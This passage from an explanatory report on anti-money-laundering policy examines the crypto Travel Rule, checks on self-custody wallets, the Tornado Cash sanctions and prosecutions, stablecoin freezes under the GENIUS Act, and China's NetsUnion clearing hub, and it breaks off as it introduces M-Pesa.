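Counting countries could also understate how much activity the rule reaches, because relatively few countries handle most of the trade. FATF publishes a separate table of 69 jurisdictions that account for about 97% of the global market. Of these, 55 report having passed a Travel Rule law, six ban exchanges, four are still working on a law (Kenya, Panama, Russia and Thailand) and four have none (Argentina, Cambodia, Colombia and Vietnam). Most trading with exchanges probably takes place under some form of Travel Rule law, though FATF does not break down the 97%.

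But a small market can still do a lot of harm. According to FATF, one financial group based in Cambodia laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, including money from scams and at least $37 million from North Korean thefts. As in the haulage example, a much smaller share of wrongdoing than of all activity may pass through a screened firm.

The Cambodian group was one supplier outside effective regulation, and customers who want to avoid a strict exchange have others. Offshore exchanges serve people in countries where the exchanges have no licence, and some tell customers to hide their location or give false information. Some also open accounts at licensed exchanges, posing as ordinary retail customers, and pass their own customers' trades through those accounts. The licensed exchange has identified its customer, as the law requires, but may know nothing about the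 people behind the trades.

Governments can at least pursue an offshore exchange. Of 114 jurisdictions that license exchanges, 39 told FATF that they also required some foreign exchanges to get a licence. Others have issued public warnings, had apps removed from app stores or restricted the exchanges' access to local banks. None of these measures reaches a transfer between two self-custody wallets, and neither would perfect enforcement of the Travel Rule.

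### Asking exchanges about the wallet at the other end

Since nobody screens a transfer between two self-custody wallets, some governments have put extra duties on the exchanges that send money to these wallets or receive it from them. The United States tried to do this in December 2020, when FinCEN proposed that banks and money services businesses, which include many crypto exchanges, report certain transactions with self-custody wallets, keep records of them and verify their own customers' identities. The proposal also covered wallets held at foreign firms in places that FinCEN considered risky.

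The proposal would have required an exchange to keep records and verify its customer for transactions above $3,000, and to report those above $10,000 to FinCEN, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*. Several smaller transactions that together exceeded $10,000 could also have required a report. The records would have included the name and physical address of the person with the outside wallet, a requirement that K2 Integrity, a consultancy, considered the most consequential part of the proposal.

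FinCEN modelled the reports on those that banks already file for large cash transactions, so the government would have received them even when no one suspected a crime. FinCEN had some evidence that the reports would be useful. In 2017 and 2018, it observed at least seventeen transactions above $10,000 between US financial institutions and self-custody wallets linked to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking group. The rule would have required a report on each. But FinCEN also noted that such hackers often move money between several self-custody wallets before they exchange it for ordinary currency. The wallet named in a report might therefore be one that no investigator knew about.

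The recipient's details would have been weaker evidence than the customer's, because the exchange can check its own customer's documents but would often have to rely on that customer for the recipient's name. Mondaq's *FinCEN Proposes Additional Requirements for Certain CVC and Digital Asset Transactions* pointed out that sometimes the customer does not know who the recipient is either, and predicted that US firms would block payments to people they could not verify.

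FinCEN initially gave the public 15 days to comment, until 4 January 2021, then reopened the comment period and later extended it. The rule never took effect. U.S. Treasury's *Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2024) listed it in August 2024 under "Completed Actions", a heading that can also cover proposals an agency has dropped. CryptoSlate dates the withdrawal to 12 April 2024, while Troutman Pepper's *FinCEN Officially Withdraws Know-Your-Customer Rule for Non-Custodial Crypto Wallets* gives 19 August and mentions widespread opposition from the industry. The decision may date from April and its publication from August.

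In the European Union, Regulation 2023/1113 requires an exchange to collect information about both parties when a customer sends cryptocurrency to a self-custody wallet or receives it from one. If the transfer exceeds 1,000 euros, the exchange must also assess whether its customer owns or controls the wallet. Singapore goes further and expects exchanges to limit these transfers to wallets that belong to the customer.

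Exchanges often check who owns a wallet by asking for a signature. Suppose Ana wants to withdraw her 5,000 euros to a self-custody wallet. The exchange sends her a random phrase, she signs it with her private key, and the exchange confirms that the signature matches the wallet's address. This is good evidence that whoever signed the phrase could use the key at that moment, but it does not prove that Ana is the only person who can. If Marek had created the wallet and signed the phrase for her, the exchange would have seen the same result.

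Suppose the wallet really is Ana's, and the next day she sends the money to Marek's wallet. The EU check does not apply, because no exchange takes part. Marek then deposits the money at his own exchange, which asks him to prove that he controls the wallet it came from, and he does so truthfully. Both exchanges have followed the regulation, but neither has a record of a payment from Ana to Marek.

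Investigators could still reconstruct the payment. Ana's exchange can link her to the first address, Marek's can link him to the second, and the ledger shows the transfer between them. But investigators would first have to suspect one of the two, then obtain records from both firms, possibly in different countries. Ana can make this harder by sending the money through another wallet. The ledger would show both transfers, but not whether the middle wallet belonged to her, to Marek or to a stranger who had sold her something. And if Marek spends the tokens without ever depositing them at an exchange, no exchange will have linked him to his address.

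So the ownership check is more useful for investigating a known suspect than for stopping payments. It also catches careless people, such as a customer who tries to send money straight to a wallet under sanctions, and every exchange that applies it adds to the record of addresses with verified owners. FATF reports that some exchanges go further and limit how much customers can send to self-custody wallets, and that some jurisdictions refuse to license platforms that allow any such transfers. A ban would stop Ana at her first step only if she had bought her tokens from a licensed exchange, and she could still get them from unlicensed brokers and private sellers.

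### Did these rules drive users into self-custody?

The haulier model suggests that users should have moved to self-custodied wallets, since a wallet costs almost nothing to set up. Several people predicted this. Mondaq's commentary warned that the American proposal could leave exchanges with verified customers while pushing many others, including criminals, into "a sea of unhosted wallets".

FinCEN used a version of the same argument to justify its short comment period. It said that undue delay would encourage people to move assets connected with illicit finance from regulated firms to self-custody wallets or to exchanges that ignored the rules. Although FinCEN was thinking of people who would act before the rule took effect, it still expected some targets of its proposed screening to respond by leaving regulated firms.

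These are forecasts, and the American proposal did not test them because FinCEN never brought it into force. They are also difficult to test elsewhere, because a researcher would need to know how much money was in self-custody before and after a rule, and FATF could not establish even the volume of transfers between wallets. Growth in self-custody after a rule would not show that the rule had caused it. Some people hold their own keys because they worry that an exchange will fail or lose their money to hackers, and others because they need a wallet to use decentralised finance, which offers trading and lending through software.

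The EU rule offers a better test because it has a fixed threshold. If customers dislike the ownership check, withdrawals to self-custody wallets should bunch just below 1,000 euros, as the importer's cash deposits did below $10,000. Comparing withdrawals from EU exchanges with those from similar exchanges elsewhere, before and after the rule, could separate its effect from a general change in habits, much as the mortgage studies compared counties. Exchanges have the necessary records, though they would need to separate transfers to private wallets from transfers to other firms.

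Bunching would still show only that customers avoid the check, since someone who splits a withdrawal into six payments of 900 euros has used the exchange six times. The customers who matter most for coverage stop using exchanges altogether and leave no further records there. To count them, a researcher would have to identify private wallets on the ledger and estimate which belong to former customers, which runs into the same labelling problem that FATF could not solve in 2021.

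## Rules aimed at crypto software and stablecoin issuers

When two people pay each other from self-custody wallets, no exchange can screen the payment. Software still carries it out, though, and if they pay in a stablecoin, a company issued the token. Governments have tried to control both the software and the issuers. The United States sanctioned a piece of software in 2022 and lifted the sanctions in 2025, after losing in court. Rules for stablecoin issuers have been easier to apply, because an issuer is a company that can obey an order.

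### How Tornado Cash hides a payment

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a tool that breaks the visible link between the sender and the recipient of a payment. It consists of smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain that run when somebody sends them an instruction. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives the innocent example of friends who collect money for a surprise party and don't want the guest of honour to see the payments on the public ledger.

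Suppose Ana puts 1 ether (ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) into a mixer's pool, which accepts only deposits of that size. Later she withdraws 1 ETH to a new address by supplying a cryptographic proof that she made one of the deposits and has not already withdrawn it, without revealing which one. If 1,000 people have money in the pool, an observer has a one in a thousand chance of matching her withdrawal to her deposit. If she is the only depositor, the mixer gives her no privacy. Criminals who use a mixer therefore need other people to use it too.

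Nobody holds Ana's money the way an exchange would. In 2020 the developers gave up the power to change the pools, so they cannot block a deposit, return one or switch the pools off.

### Sanctions on a program

On 8 August 2022, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) put the crypto mixer Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which prohibited Americans from dealing with the listed addresses. According to Ledger Insights' *NY Fed paper*, the Treasury said people had used the mixer to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including at least $455 million stolen on behalf of North Korea. Elliptic, a blockchain analytics company, thought $7 billion was closer to the total that had passed through the mixer, and put the criminal part at about $1.5 billion. OFAC had previously listed countries, companies and people, but never a smart contract that runs without anyone holding the money.

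Six Ethereum users sued a month later. A federal court in Texas sided with the Treasury in August 2023, but the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed that decision in November 2024 (*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*).

The case depended on the meaning of "property". The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most US sanctions, lets the president block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The judges held that property is something a person can own, and that nobody can own the unchangeable pools because nobody can sell them, alter them or keep anyone else from using them. A North Korean hacker could still use them after the sanctions.

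The Treasury also argued that the pools were contracts or services, both of which its regulations count as property. The court rejected this. A contract needs at least two parties, and a program that runs by itself has no second party. A service involves somebody doing work, and the judges thought the pools were more like a tool. They accepted that the government had good reason to worry about laundering but said that only Congress could update the statute, which dates from 1977. Their ruling covered only the unchangeable pools, not the parts of Tornado Cash that somebody still controlled.

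The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025. Congress could still pass a law that allows sanctions on software, but they would work only if the people around the software cooperated, because a program cannot comply by itself.

### Who cooperated with the sanctions

Brownworth and colleagues tested this with Ethereum's records from January 2020 to December 2023. They compared activity before and after the announcement, then looked at which network participants kept processing Tornado Cash transactions.

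Average weekly transactions on the sanctioned mixer fell by 72%, with deposits dropping from about 1,184 to 307 and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341. The number of new addresses making deposits fell from about 297 a week to 70. The study had no unsanctioned mixer for comparison, and cryptocurrency prices had already crashed that year, so the sanctions may not account for the whole fall, although activity dropped abruptly when they were announced and stayed low.

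After the sanctions, however, the 0.1 ETH pool held about 1,540 more waiting deposits on average than before, and the 1 ETH and 10 ETH pools also grew. Only the 100 ETH pool, which holds most of the money, shrank. The comparison slightly overstates the growth, because the earlier average includes 2020, when the pools were new. But the smallest pools recovered to their level before the sanctions. A person hiding a small sum still had plenty of other deposits to hide among, while a thief with millions had fewer than before.

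The sanctions targeted a program, but intermediary companies that could comply with them probably caused part of the decline. Tornado Cash's main websites went offline, so users needed more skill to reach the pools, and some exchanges began to block transactions with the listed addresses.

Other participants could have refused as well. A company called a builder usually selects transactions and assembles them into a block, the batch that Ethereum adds to its ledger. A proposer, which the network picks at random for each block, chooses among the builders' offers. Thousands of other computers, called nodes, then check the chosen block and accept it.

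| Participant | How it could refuse | What the study found |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Stop using the mixer | Weekly transactions fell by 72% |
| Builders | Leave the mixer's transactions out of blocks | Most large builders stopped including them, but only after the August 2023 ruling |
| Proposers | Accept blocks only from builders that leave them out | The two largest kept accepting them, and some smaller ones never did |
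| Nodes | Reject blocks that contain them | No sign that any refused |

The further participants were from the user, the less they cooperated. The study measures cooperation rather than compliance because a foreign builder that processed these transactions may have broken no law, and the ledger does not record where participants are located.

Builders mostly ignored the sanctions for a year. Then a court confirmed that the Treasury could apply them to smart contracts, and within weeks builders responsible for 89% of blocks stopped including the mixer's transactions. Across all builders, the fall in the share of blocks with such transactions is only weakly significant. The fall is much larger when the study excludes two builders that kept including them, but excluding those builders was bound to have that effect. The timing suggests that many builders had been waiting to learn whether the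 rule was lawful. If so, the Fifth Circuit's decision may have led some of them to include the transactions again, but the data end a year before that decision.

Even so, the mixer kept working. By late 2023, a company called Titan Builder was assembling nearly all the blocks that contained Tornado Cash transactions among the builders in the study. Titan had built 10.6% of Ethereum's blocks since it started in February. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so Titan would build one roughly every two minutes, and a user of the mixer would have only a short wait even if every other builder refused the transaction. The study concludes that Ethereum's resistance to censorship is fragile because it depends on so few companies. That is fair, but anyone can become a builder, so the government would have to persuade Titan and then every company that might replace it.

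Money does not seem to explain why some participants kept including Tornado Cash transactions, since blocks with those transactions earned 15% to 23% less in priority fees. The study attributes their choice to philosophical reasons, but the choice is equally consistent with indifference or a belief that the sanctions did not apply to them.

### The people who write the software

Governments can prosecute the developers of crypto software. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev, one of Tornado Cash's developers, of money laundering in 2024 and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. In the United States, prosecutors charged his colleague Roman Storm with three counts of conspiracy. According to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*, they accused him of knowingly helping criminals hide more than $1 billion, running an unlicensed money transmitting business, and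 continuing to operate Tornado Cash after the sanctions. In August 2025, a jury convicted him on the licensing charge but could not agree on the other two.

Prosecutors asked in early 2026 to retry both of those charges in October. Storm asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to acquit him on all charges. She heard arguments in April 2026 but did not rule, according to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*, so even the conviction was still open to challenge at that point.

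Storm's lawyers say that Tornado Cash is a lawful tool, that criminals' use of it doesn't make him guilty for maintaining it, and that convicting him would violate the First Amendment by punishing him for publishing software. Prosecutors say he helped money launderers and profited from them. Patrick Wilson of the Solana Policy Institute, an industry group, called the government's view "alarming" because it could turn lawful work into a crime once enough criminals use the result, and nobody has said how many would be enough.

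Each side's account fits only part of the service. The pools ran without anyone operating them, but Storm also updated and maintained other parts of the service, and he could have stopped. A court can reasonably treat writing the code and running a business around it as different acts. Punishing him for writing the code would come close to punishing speech, while punishing him for running the business is more ordinary. FinCEN drew a similar line in US guidance in 2019, when it said that someone who only supplies anonymising software is not a money transmitter, but someone who uses it to accept and transmit money is.

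US policy has since moved in the developers' favour. In August 2025 a senior Justice Department official said that prosecutors would bring no new charges of this kind over truly decentralised software if only the users control their money. In July 2025 the House of Representatives had passed a version of the CLARITY Act, a bill on the structure of crypto markets, that would exempt developers who never control customers' money from the rules for money transmitters. Some in the industry think the bill does too little. Charles Hoskinson, who founded the cryptocurrency Cardano, has said he opposes it mainly over developers' liability, according to Asianet Newsable's *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet*.

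Prosecuting a developer doesn't stop a program that the developer no longer controls. The pools kept running after Storm's arrest in 2023. Prosecution may discourage other people from writing mixers or maintaining websites for them, but it may equally lead them to publish anonymously and give up control sooner, since control exposes them to liability.

### Websites and hidden controllers

Most people reach the trading and lending software of decentralised finance (DeFi) through a website or app. These "front ends" have owners, so they seem practical to regulate. In December 2024, the US tax authorities issued a rule that would have required trading front ends to report their customers' sales from 2027, as stockbrokers do. Congress repealed it in April 2025 under a procedure that also bars the agency from issuing a substantially similar rule unless a new law allows it. Supporters of the repeal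 argued that front-end operators do not hold customers' money and often do not know who their customers are. Congress's tax staff expected the repeal to cost about $3.9 billion in revenue over ten years.

FATF wants governments to take the opposite approach. Its *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance* (2026) describes DeFi as a small but fast-growing part of the market, in which banks and exchanges increasingly take part. FATF's standards apply wherever a person or company has "control or sufficient influence" over a DeFi service. Possible signs of control include holding many of the voting tokens, being able to upgrade the software, and receiving much of the profit.

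Few governments have applied this test so far. Of 142 jurisdictions that reported, 132 had not implemented the standards for qualifying DeFi services, and only two had licensed or registered any, according to The Tribune's *FATF flags rising misuse of decentralised finance by criminals*. Yet many supposedly decentralised services have people in charge. In the SafeMoon and Forsage fraud cases, which FATF cites, the perpetrators secretly kept control of key functions and diverted customers' assets. Officials can impose duties on the people who control a service once they have identified them.

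FATF also suggests putting checks into the software, such as screening against sanctions lists or requiring proof that an exchange has already identified the user. But smart contracts are usually public, so if a service adds a check, somebody else can publish a copy without it, and users who want to avoid the check can switch to the copy. The original service may still keep most of its customers, because a trading pool with more money in it offers better prices.

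Where nobody controls a service, FATF advises regulators to concentrate on the "choke points" around it: exchanges, front ends and stablecoin issuers, according to PYMNTS's *FATF Warns ‘DeFi’ Label Is Leaving Centralized Platforms Outside AML Rules*. An exchange loses control over customers who leave, and a front end can do little about people who use the smart contract directly. But a stablecoin issuer keeps its power over a token wherever the token goes. A chip maker is similar in that respect, because companies that train AI in-house still depend on its chips.

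### How an issuer freezes a token

A stablecoin is also a smart contract, with a table of how many tokens each address holds. A holder who wants to pay somebody signs an instruction, and the contract changes the table. For most large stablecoins, though, the issuer holds a special key that lets it give the contract other instructions. A freeze usually works like this:

1. The police, a sanctions list or a blockchain analytics company identifies an address linked to a crime.
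2. The issuer checks the request and uses its key to add the address to a deny list in the contract.
3. Whenever anyone tries to move tokens from that address, the contract consults the list and rejects the transfer.
4. If an authority orders it, the issuer destroys the frozen tokens ("burning" them) and creates the same number for the victim or the state.

If the issuer freezes Marek's self-custody wallet, he can still sign instructions with his key, but the tokens will not move. The issuer does not need to know who he is or to involve an exchange, so it can act against a payment between two self-custody wallets that the Travel Rule and wallet checks do not cover. It can freeze only its own tokens. Nobody can freeze bitcoin or ether this way, because they have no issuer.

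An issuer can also use an allow list, so that only approved addresses can hold or receive the token. This makes the issuer a conventional gatekeeper, because it can require identification before anyone receives a token, even in a self-custody wallet. FATF describes a Swiss company that plans to do this for a Swiss franc stablecoin. Banks and exchanges would verify each holder, and the token's smart contract would allow transfers only between wallets on the list.

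Deny lists are more common. They burden ordinary users less, but the issuer has to learn about a bad address before it can act, and anyone can create a new address in seconds. An allow list avoids this problem but excludes everyone who doesn't want to identify themselves. FATF acknowledges that allow lists may push people who value their privacy out of stablecoins. An issuer that competes for customers therefore has a reason to prefer a deny list, unless the law forces its rivals to use an allow list too.

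### The GENIUS Act and FATF's advice

The GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025, is the first federal US statute on stablecoins used for payments. It treats issuers as financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act, so they take on most of a bank's duties. Issuers must also be able to block, freeze and reject unlawful transactions, and must comply with lawful orders to seize, freeze or burn their tokens or block their transfer.

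Foreign issuers must also be able to obey such orders if they want US exchanges to offer their tokens. This matters because Tether, which issues USDT, the largest stablecoin, is based abroad. The rule works through exchanges, but its effects go beyond their customers, because a foreign issuer that adds a freeze function to stay on US exchanges can also freeze tokens that never pass through one.

The Act takes effect by 18 January 2027 and leaves much of the detail to rules from the Treasury and the banking regulators. One of the hardest questions for these rules is how much an issuer must do about people who are not its customers. An issuer usually deals directly only with exchanges and large institutions that buy or redeem tokens. Everyone else gets them second-hand, and FATF finds that most illicit activity happens in this secondary market. The Act exempts direct transfers between two individuals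 from its limits on which stablecoins people may use, and it does not treat people who write wallet software as providers of crypto services.

FATF's advice of March 2026 is not binding, and most of it consists of measures for governments to "consider". FATF suggests that governments require issuers to keep the technical ability to freeze, burn and withdraw tokens in the secondary market, to identify people who redeem them, and to use allow lists or deny lists according to the risk. It also suggests that governments consider making issuers monitor where their tokens go. The most practical suggestion for issuers themselves is a contact point for the police, staffed day and night.

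Some governments have already gone further. Licensed stablecoin issuers in Kazakhstan's financial centre must have procedures to restrict or freeze tokens linked to illicit activity. Germany licensed an issuer on the condition that it verify who owns a self-custody wallet before redeeming tokens to it. In the EU, by contrast, issuing tokens pegged to several currencies or to other assets does not by itself give a company anti-money-laundering duties. Regulators can refuse to authorise such an issuer if its plans create a serious risk of money laundering, and they may treat the absence of any regulated intermediary as a sign of that risk.

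### How much issuers freeze, and how quickly

AMLBot, a company that sells crypto compliance services, counted about $3.3 billion in USDT that Tether froze between 2023 and 2025, and about $109 million in freezes over the same period by Circle, which issues USDC, the second-largest stablecoin. The gap is far larger than the difference in the tokens' size, which shows how much freezing depends on the issuer's own policy.

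These sums are large compared with what governments usually recover from criminals, but small compared with estimated illicit activity. Chainalysis's figures, cited earlier, imply about $129 billion in illicit stablecoin transactions in 2025. Three years of freezes by Tether come to less than 3% of that. This comparison understates the share of criminal money that Tether freezes, because transaction volume counts the same money each time it moves, while a freeze counts it once. A better denominator would be the amount of criminal money held in stablecoins at any moment, but nobody seems to have a good estimate of it.

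Slow freezes are a bigger weakness than the law. AMLBot reported in 2025 that holders moved about $78 million in USDT out of addresses after Tether had begun to freeze them. Tether needed several people to approve a freeze and recorded the first approval on the public ledger before the others signed, so anyone watching could see the freeze coming. In one case the gap lasted about 44 minutes, while moving the tokens takes seconds or minutes.

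That counts only the delay inside the issuer. Before that, the victim has to notice the theft, investigators have to follow the money, and someone has to send a request that the issuer will accept. In the Singapore case from the previous section, the issuer had barred the outside wallet with links to terrorist financing. The wallet must have passed on more than $6 million in USDT before then, because it could not have done so afterwards.

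Thieves can also limit how long they are exposed to action by a stablecoin issuer. According to FATF, North Korean hackers often launder stolen money through mixers and other blockchains, then convert it to USDT shortly before selling it to a broker for ordinary money. The issuer can act only in the short time before that sale, so these hackers are much harder to catch than a criminal who keeps savings in USDT for a year.

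### Scoring coins at the point of conversion

Freezing requires somebody to find the money while it is moving. *An approach to anti-money laundering compliance for cryptoassets* (Aldasoro, Frost and colleagues, 2025), from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, instead proposes checking the money when it arrives at a bank or exchange. Whenever someone wants to convert cryptocurrency to ordinary money, the bank or exchange would look up the coins' history on the public ledger and score how likely they are to be linked to crime.

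Suppose Marek wants to sell stablecoins worth 10,000 euros. Coins worth 8,000 euros came from Ana's wallet, which her exchange had verified, and the rest came from a wallet on a deny list. If clean coins score 100 and tainted ones score 0, his balance averages 80. A bank that requires 90 will turn him away or ask questions, while a bank that requires 70 will pay him. (The averaging and thresholds are only for illustration.) Regulators could be strict and allow only coins from approved wallets, or lenient and bar only coins from known criminals.

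The economists hope the score would change how people behave long before conversion. If Marek knows that his bank will check, he has a reason to check Ana's wallet before he accepts her money, and tainted coins should sell at a discount. Holders would then do some of the screening that no exchange can do. The idea is attractive because it uses the ledger and does not require anyone to identify everyone who held the coins.

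The approach also depends on scores that people can trust. Each bitcoin payment leaves a traceable unit on the ledger, but stablecoins mix together in an address's balance, so the score has to rely on the wallets they passed through. Analytics companies categorize those wallets differently, which FATF notes makes their results hard to compare. The same coins could therefore pass at one bank and fail at another. Holders could also lose points for money they never asked for. Soon after the 2022 sanctions on Tornado Cash, somebody used it to send small amounts of ether to well-known people, who could not refuse it.

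### Where issuers lose their power

Issuers currently have an unusually wide reach. About 90% of stablecoins had a central issuer or similar body in mid-2025, and tokens backed by ordinary currencies made up 95% of the stablecoin market's value that October. If Chainalysis is right about how much illicit crypto volume is in stablecoins, issuers could in principle act on most of it, including transfers that no exchange handles.

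Users can, however, switch to stablecoins that have no freeze function, such as DAI, which is backed by other virtual assets. After Tether froze USDT in mid-2025 at addresses linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, FATF warned that sanctioned Iranians might move to tokens like DAI, but it did not report that they had. Some criminal networks are also developing their own stablecoins that resist freezing, according to CNA's *Organised crime groups move billions through crypto, global financial crime watchdog warns* (2026).

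Switching to another token, like switching to a self-custody wallet, takes little technical effort, but a token is useful only if other people accept it. The unlicensed brokers who turn criminals' crypto into cash typically demand the big stablecoins, and a token that only criminals want would make its users easy to spot. This probably explains why USDT remains popular with people who know that Tether can freeze it. If brokers and suppliers began to accept something else, the issuers' power could weaken quickly.

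Criminals can also keep the popular token but make it harder for the issuer to freeze. A "wrapped" token is a claim, on one blockchain, to a stablecoin locked up on another. The issuer can freeze the locked tokens, but that hurts everyone who holds a claim on them, and the issuer cannot single out the thief. Some stablecoins have two issuers in different countries whose tokens are indistinguishable, so investigators may first have to work out which company to ask.

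People who never convert their tokens to ordinary money avoid both the proposed scoring system and any check at redemption. Their tokens can still be frozen if somebody has the power to freeze them and an investigator has found the address. For example, the buyers and sellers in the North Korean purchases of military equipment with USDT may never need a bank, but Tether could still freeze the tokens they use.

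### Privacy and due process

Much of the case against these rules concerns lawful users. Payments on a public ledger can expose a person's salary, donations and savings to anyone who learns one address, and a mixer is one of the few remedies. The US Treasury told Congress in early 2026 that mixers can serve legitimate financial privacy purposes, as Asianet Newsable reported. Supporters of controls reply that a mixer that protects lawful users also protects launderers, since each group needs the other's deposits. Both points are true, and the Tornado Cash sanctions show how blunt a response can be when a government can only discourage everybody. The number of users fell steeply, but the criminals among them were the least likely to be deterred by a sanctions list.

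Freezing is more precise but gives a company a lot of power. If an issuer freezes Marek's wallet by mistake, he may find out only when a payment fails. He probably has no contract with the issuer, and he may not know who asked for the freeze or where to appeal, whereas a bank customer can at least go to a branch. The GENIUS Act deals with part of this problem. An order that an issuer must obey has to identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable particularity and be open to review or appeal.

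It does not fully cover freezes that an issuer makes on its own judgement or after an informal request from the police. These freezes are often the fastest, and a slow procedure helps thieves who can move money in minutes. A possible compromise is to let the issuer freeze tokens at once for a few days, then release them unless a court or agency confirms the freeze. A mistaken freeze would still hurt Marek if his rent was due that week, but he would know when it would end and who had to justify it.

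## Payment services that moved away from banks

Most people who stop paying through their bank switch to a non-bank payment firm, which moves customers' money without a banking licence. Examples include the companies behind Alipay in China, M-Pesa in Kenya and Cash App in the United States. Regulators therefore still have a firm to regulate, except in the rare cases where people pay each other in stablecoins from self-custody wallets.

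Convenience drove much of the move. Digital payment in China grew out of online shopping, according to Ma's *More firms join central clearing house as China ramps up oversight*. In the United States, 46.4% of households used a non-bank online payment service in 2021, according to a survey by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits (FDIC, *Recordkeeping for Custodial Accounts*, 2024). Households used these services mostly for ordinary purposes such as shopping, paying bills and sending money, and an ordinary shopper had little to gain from avoiding a bank's questions. Lighter regulation may also have helped the new firms grow, but unlike the mortgage study, this evidence doesn't separate the two causes.

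### Ten payments and one bank entry

A bank normally gives each customer an account on its own ledger. It knows who made each payment, when, and for how much, and it can compare the payment with the customer's usual activity.

A payment firm typically opens a single pooled account at a bank "for the benefit of" all its customers, then keeps its own ledger of how much belongs to each, as Fenwick's *FDIC Proposes More Oversight on Custodial Deposit Accounts* explains. If 1,000 customers hold $50 each, the bank sees one customer with $50,000.

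The bank loses even more detail when the firm nets payments, which means offsetting outgoing money against incoming money and transferring only the difference. Suppose customers of a payment app make or receive ten payments in a day, and each evening the app settles with a processor for all the money that entered or left.

| Type of payment | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Between two customers of the app | 4 | $980 |
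| From the app's customers to people outside | 4 | $2,980 |
| From people outside to the app's customers | 2 | $2,100 |

The first four payments never reach the bank because the app only changes its own ledger. The other six leave the app owing a net $880 ($2,980 minus $2,100), so the bank sees one $880 entry for ten payments worth $6,060. If one more customer had received $880 from outside that day, the bank would have seen no entry.

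Suppose one of these customers received $900 from another app user and $1,600 from outside, then sent the whole $2,500 to a stranger within an hour. Money that passes straight through an account is a common warning sign of laundering. If the customer had an account at a bank, the bank's software might have raised an alert, but in this example only the app can detect the pattern. The bank can still check who owns the app and watch its totals. It can also close the pooled account, but that would cut off all of the app's customers.

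Pooling is often harmless. Prepaid cards generally work this way, and the FDIC says that accounts of this type have been part of US banking for decades. The payment firm's ledger still holds the detail, so the risk depends on whether that ledger is accurate, whether the firm has to screen its customers and whether officials can get the records.

### China's direct connections

The People's Bank of China issued the first licences to payment firms in 2011, including one to Alipay. Several years later, it concluded that it could not see enough of what these firms did.

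Alipay and its main rival, Tencent's WeChat Pay, needed to move money between customers of many banks. China had no suitable public system for online payments, so the two services made separate agreements with dozens of banks, according to CGAP's *Public Clearinghouse Could Shake Up China’s Mobile Payment Market*. These agreements let them do their own clearing (working out who owes what) and settlement (moving the money), although they had no licence for settlement.

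Suppose Li banks at Bank A and wants to pay 1,000 yuan to Wang, who banks at Bank B. In simplified form, the payment worked like this:

1. Bank A moved 1,000 yuan from Li's account to Alipay's account at the same bank.
2. Alipay recorded on its ledger that Li had paid Wang.
3. Bank B moved 1,000 yuan from Alipay's account there to Wang's account.

Bank A knew that Li had paid Alipay, and Bank B knew that Alipay had paid Wang, but only Alipay could tell that Li had paid Wang. No money moved between the two banks, so the central bank's system for interbank transfers had nothing to record.

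This became a large gap. Ma reports that payments through these firms reached 58.8 trillion yuan (about $8.8 trillion) in 2016, four times the previous year's total. According to CGTN's *China’s Central Bank notions all online payment connect to a unified platform*, direct connections left the central bank without details of transactions and money flows, which people could exploit to launder money, turn credit card limits into cash and make illicit transfers. CGTN does not estimate how much of this happened.

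### NetsUnion and the return of customer balances

The central bank's answer was a clearing hub called NetsUnion, which sits between the payment firms and the banks. It replaced the direct connections in stages:

- **31 March 2017:** NetsUnion began trial operation.
- **28 July 2017:** The central bank's clearing arm signed an agreement with 44 firms, including affiliates of Alibaba and Tencent, to set up the company that would run it, according to the South China Morning Post.
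- **4 August 2017:** The central bank ordered banks and payment firms to connect by 15 October, and to send all online payments that involve bank accounts through the hub from 30 June 2018.
- **October 2017:** Shortly before the deadline to connect, more than 20 payment firms, which handled most of the market, had begun to do so.
- **11 November 2017:** NetsUnion was due to clear half of the transactions on China's biggest shopping day, as China Daily's *NetsUnion Clearing to handle 50% of transactions on Nov 11* (2017) reported in advance.

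The payment firms became part-owners of NetsUnion, the hub that took over their clearing. It had 45 shareholders, and the central bank held 12%, according to Retail Banker International. Shared ownership may have made the change easier to accept, though the firms had little choice because the central bank could order both them and the banks to connect.

With NetsUnion, both halves of Li's payment pass through one system that the central bank supervises, so officials no longer depend on Alipay alone to learn where the money went. A hub also requires far fewer connections. Connecting 40 payment firms directly to 100 banks would take 4,000 links, but connecting them all to a hub takes only 140. This should help small firms, which could not easily negotiate with dozens of banks.

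But the order covers only payments that involve bank accounts. If Li pays Wang 1,000 yuan from his Alipay balance and she leaves the money in hers, the payment can stay on Alipay's ledger. The People's Bank of China collects totals for payments from wallet balances in its statistics on payment firms, but totals alone would not show that Li paid Wang.

The central bank also took charge of the customers' money. Payment firms had kept it in commercial bank accounts under their own names and could invest it. The central bank worried that firms might misuse the money, so it first required them to place at least 20% of it under central management, according to Caixin Global's *PBOC to Raise Reserve-Funds Ratio for Third-Party Payment Firms to 100%* (2018). It then raised the share each month from 9 July 2018, reaching 100% on 14 January 2019. Firms also had to close their old reserve accounts at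 commercial banks by that date, according to *PBOC Reminds Third-Party Payment Firms to Close Reserve Accounts* (Liao and Xu, 2018).

NetsUnion helps officials follow payments, while the deposit rule protects customers if a payment firm fails or spends their money. The deposit rule also cost the firms their investment income on customers' balances. NetsUnion reduces customers' privacy, because the state can use the same records to find a launderer and to follow the purchases of people who have done nothing wrong.

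### M-Pesa and the Central Bank of Kenya

In Kenya, a telephone company became the main payment provider. Safaricom, the country's largest mobile network, launched M-Pesa in March 2007. A customer gives cash to an agent, often a shopkeeper, who credits her phone. She sends the money by text message, and the recipient can collect cash from another agent.

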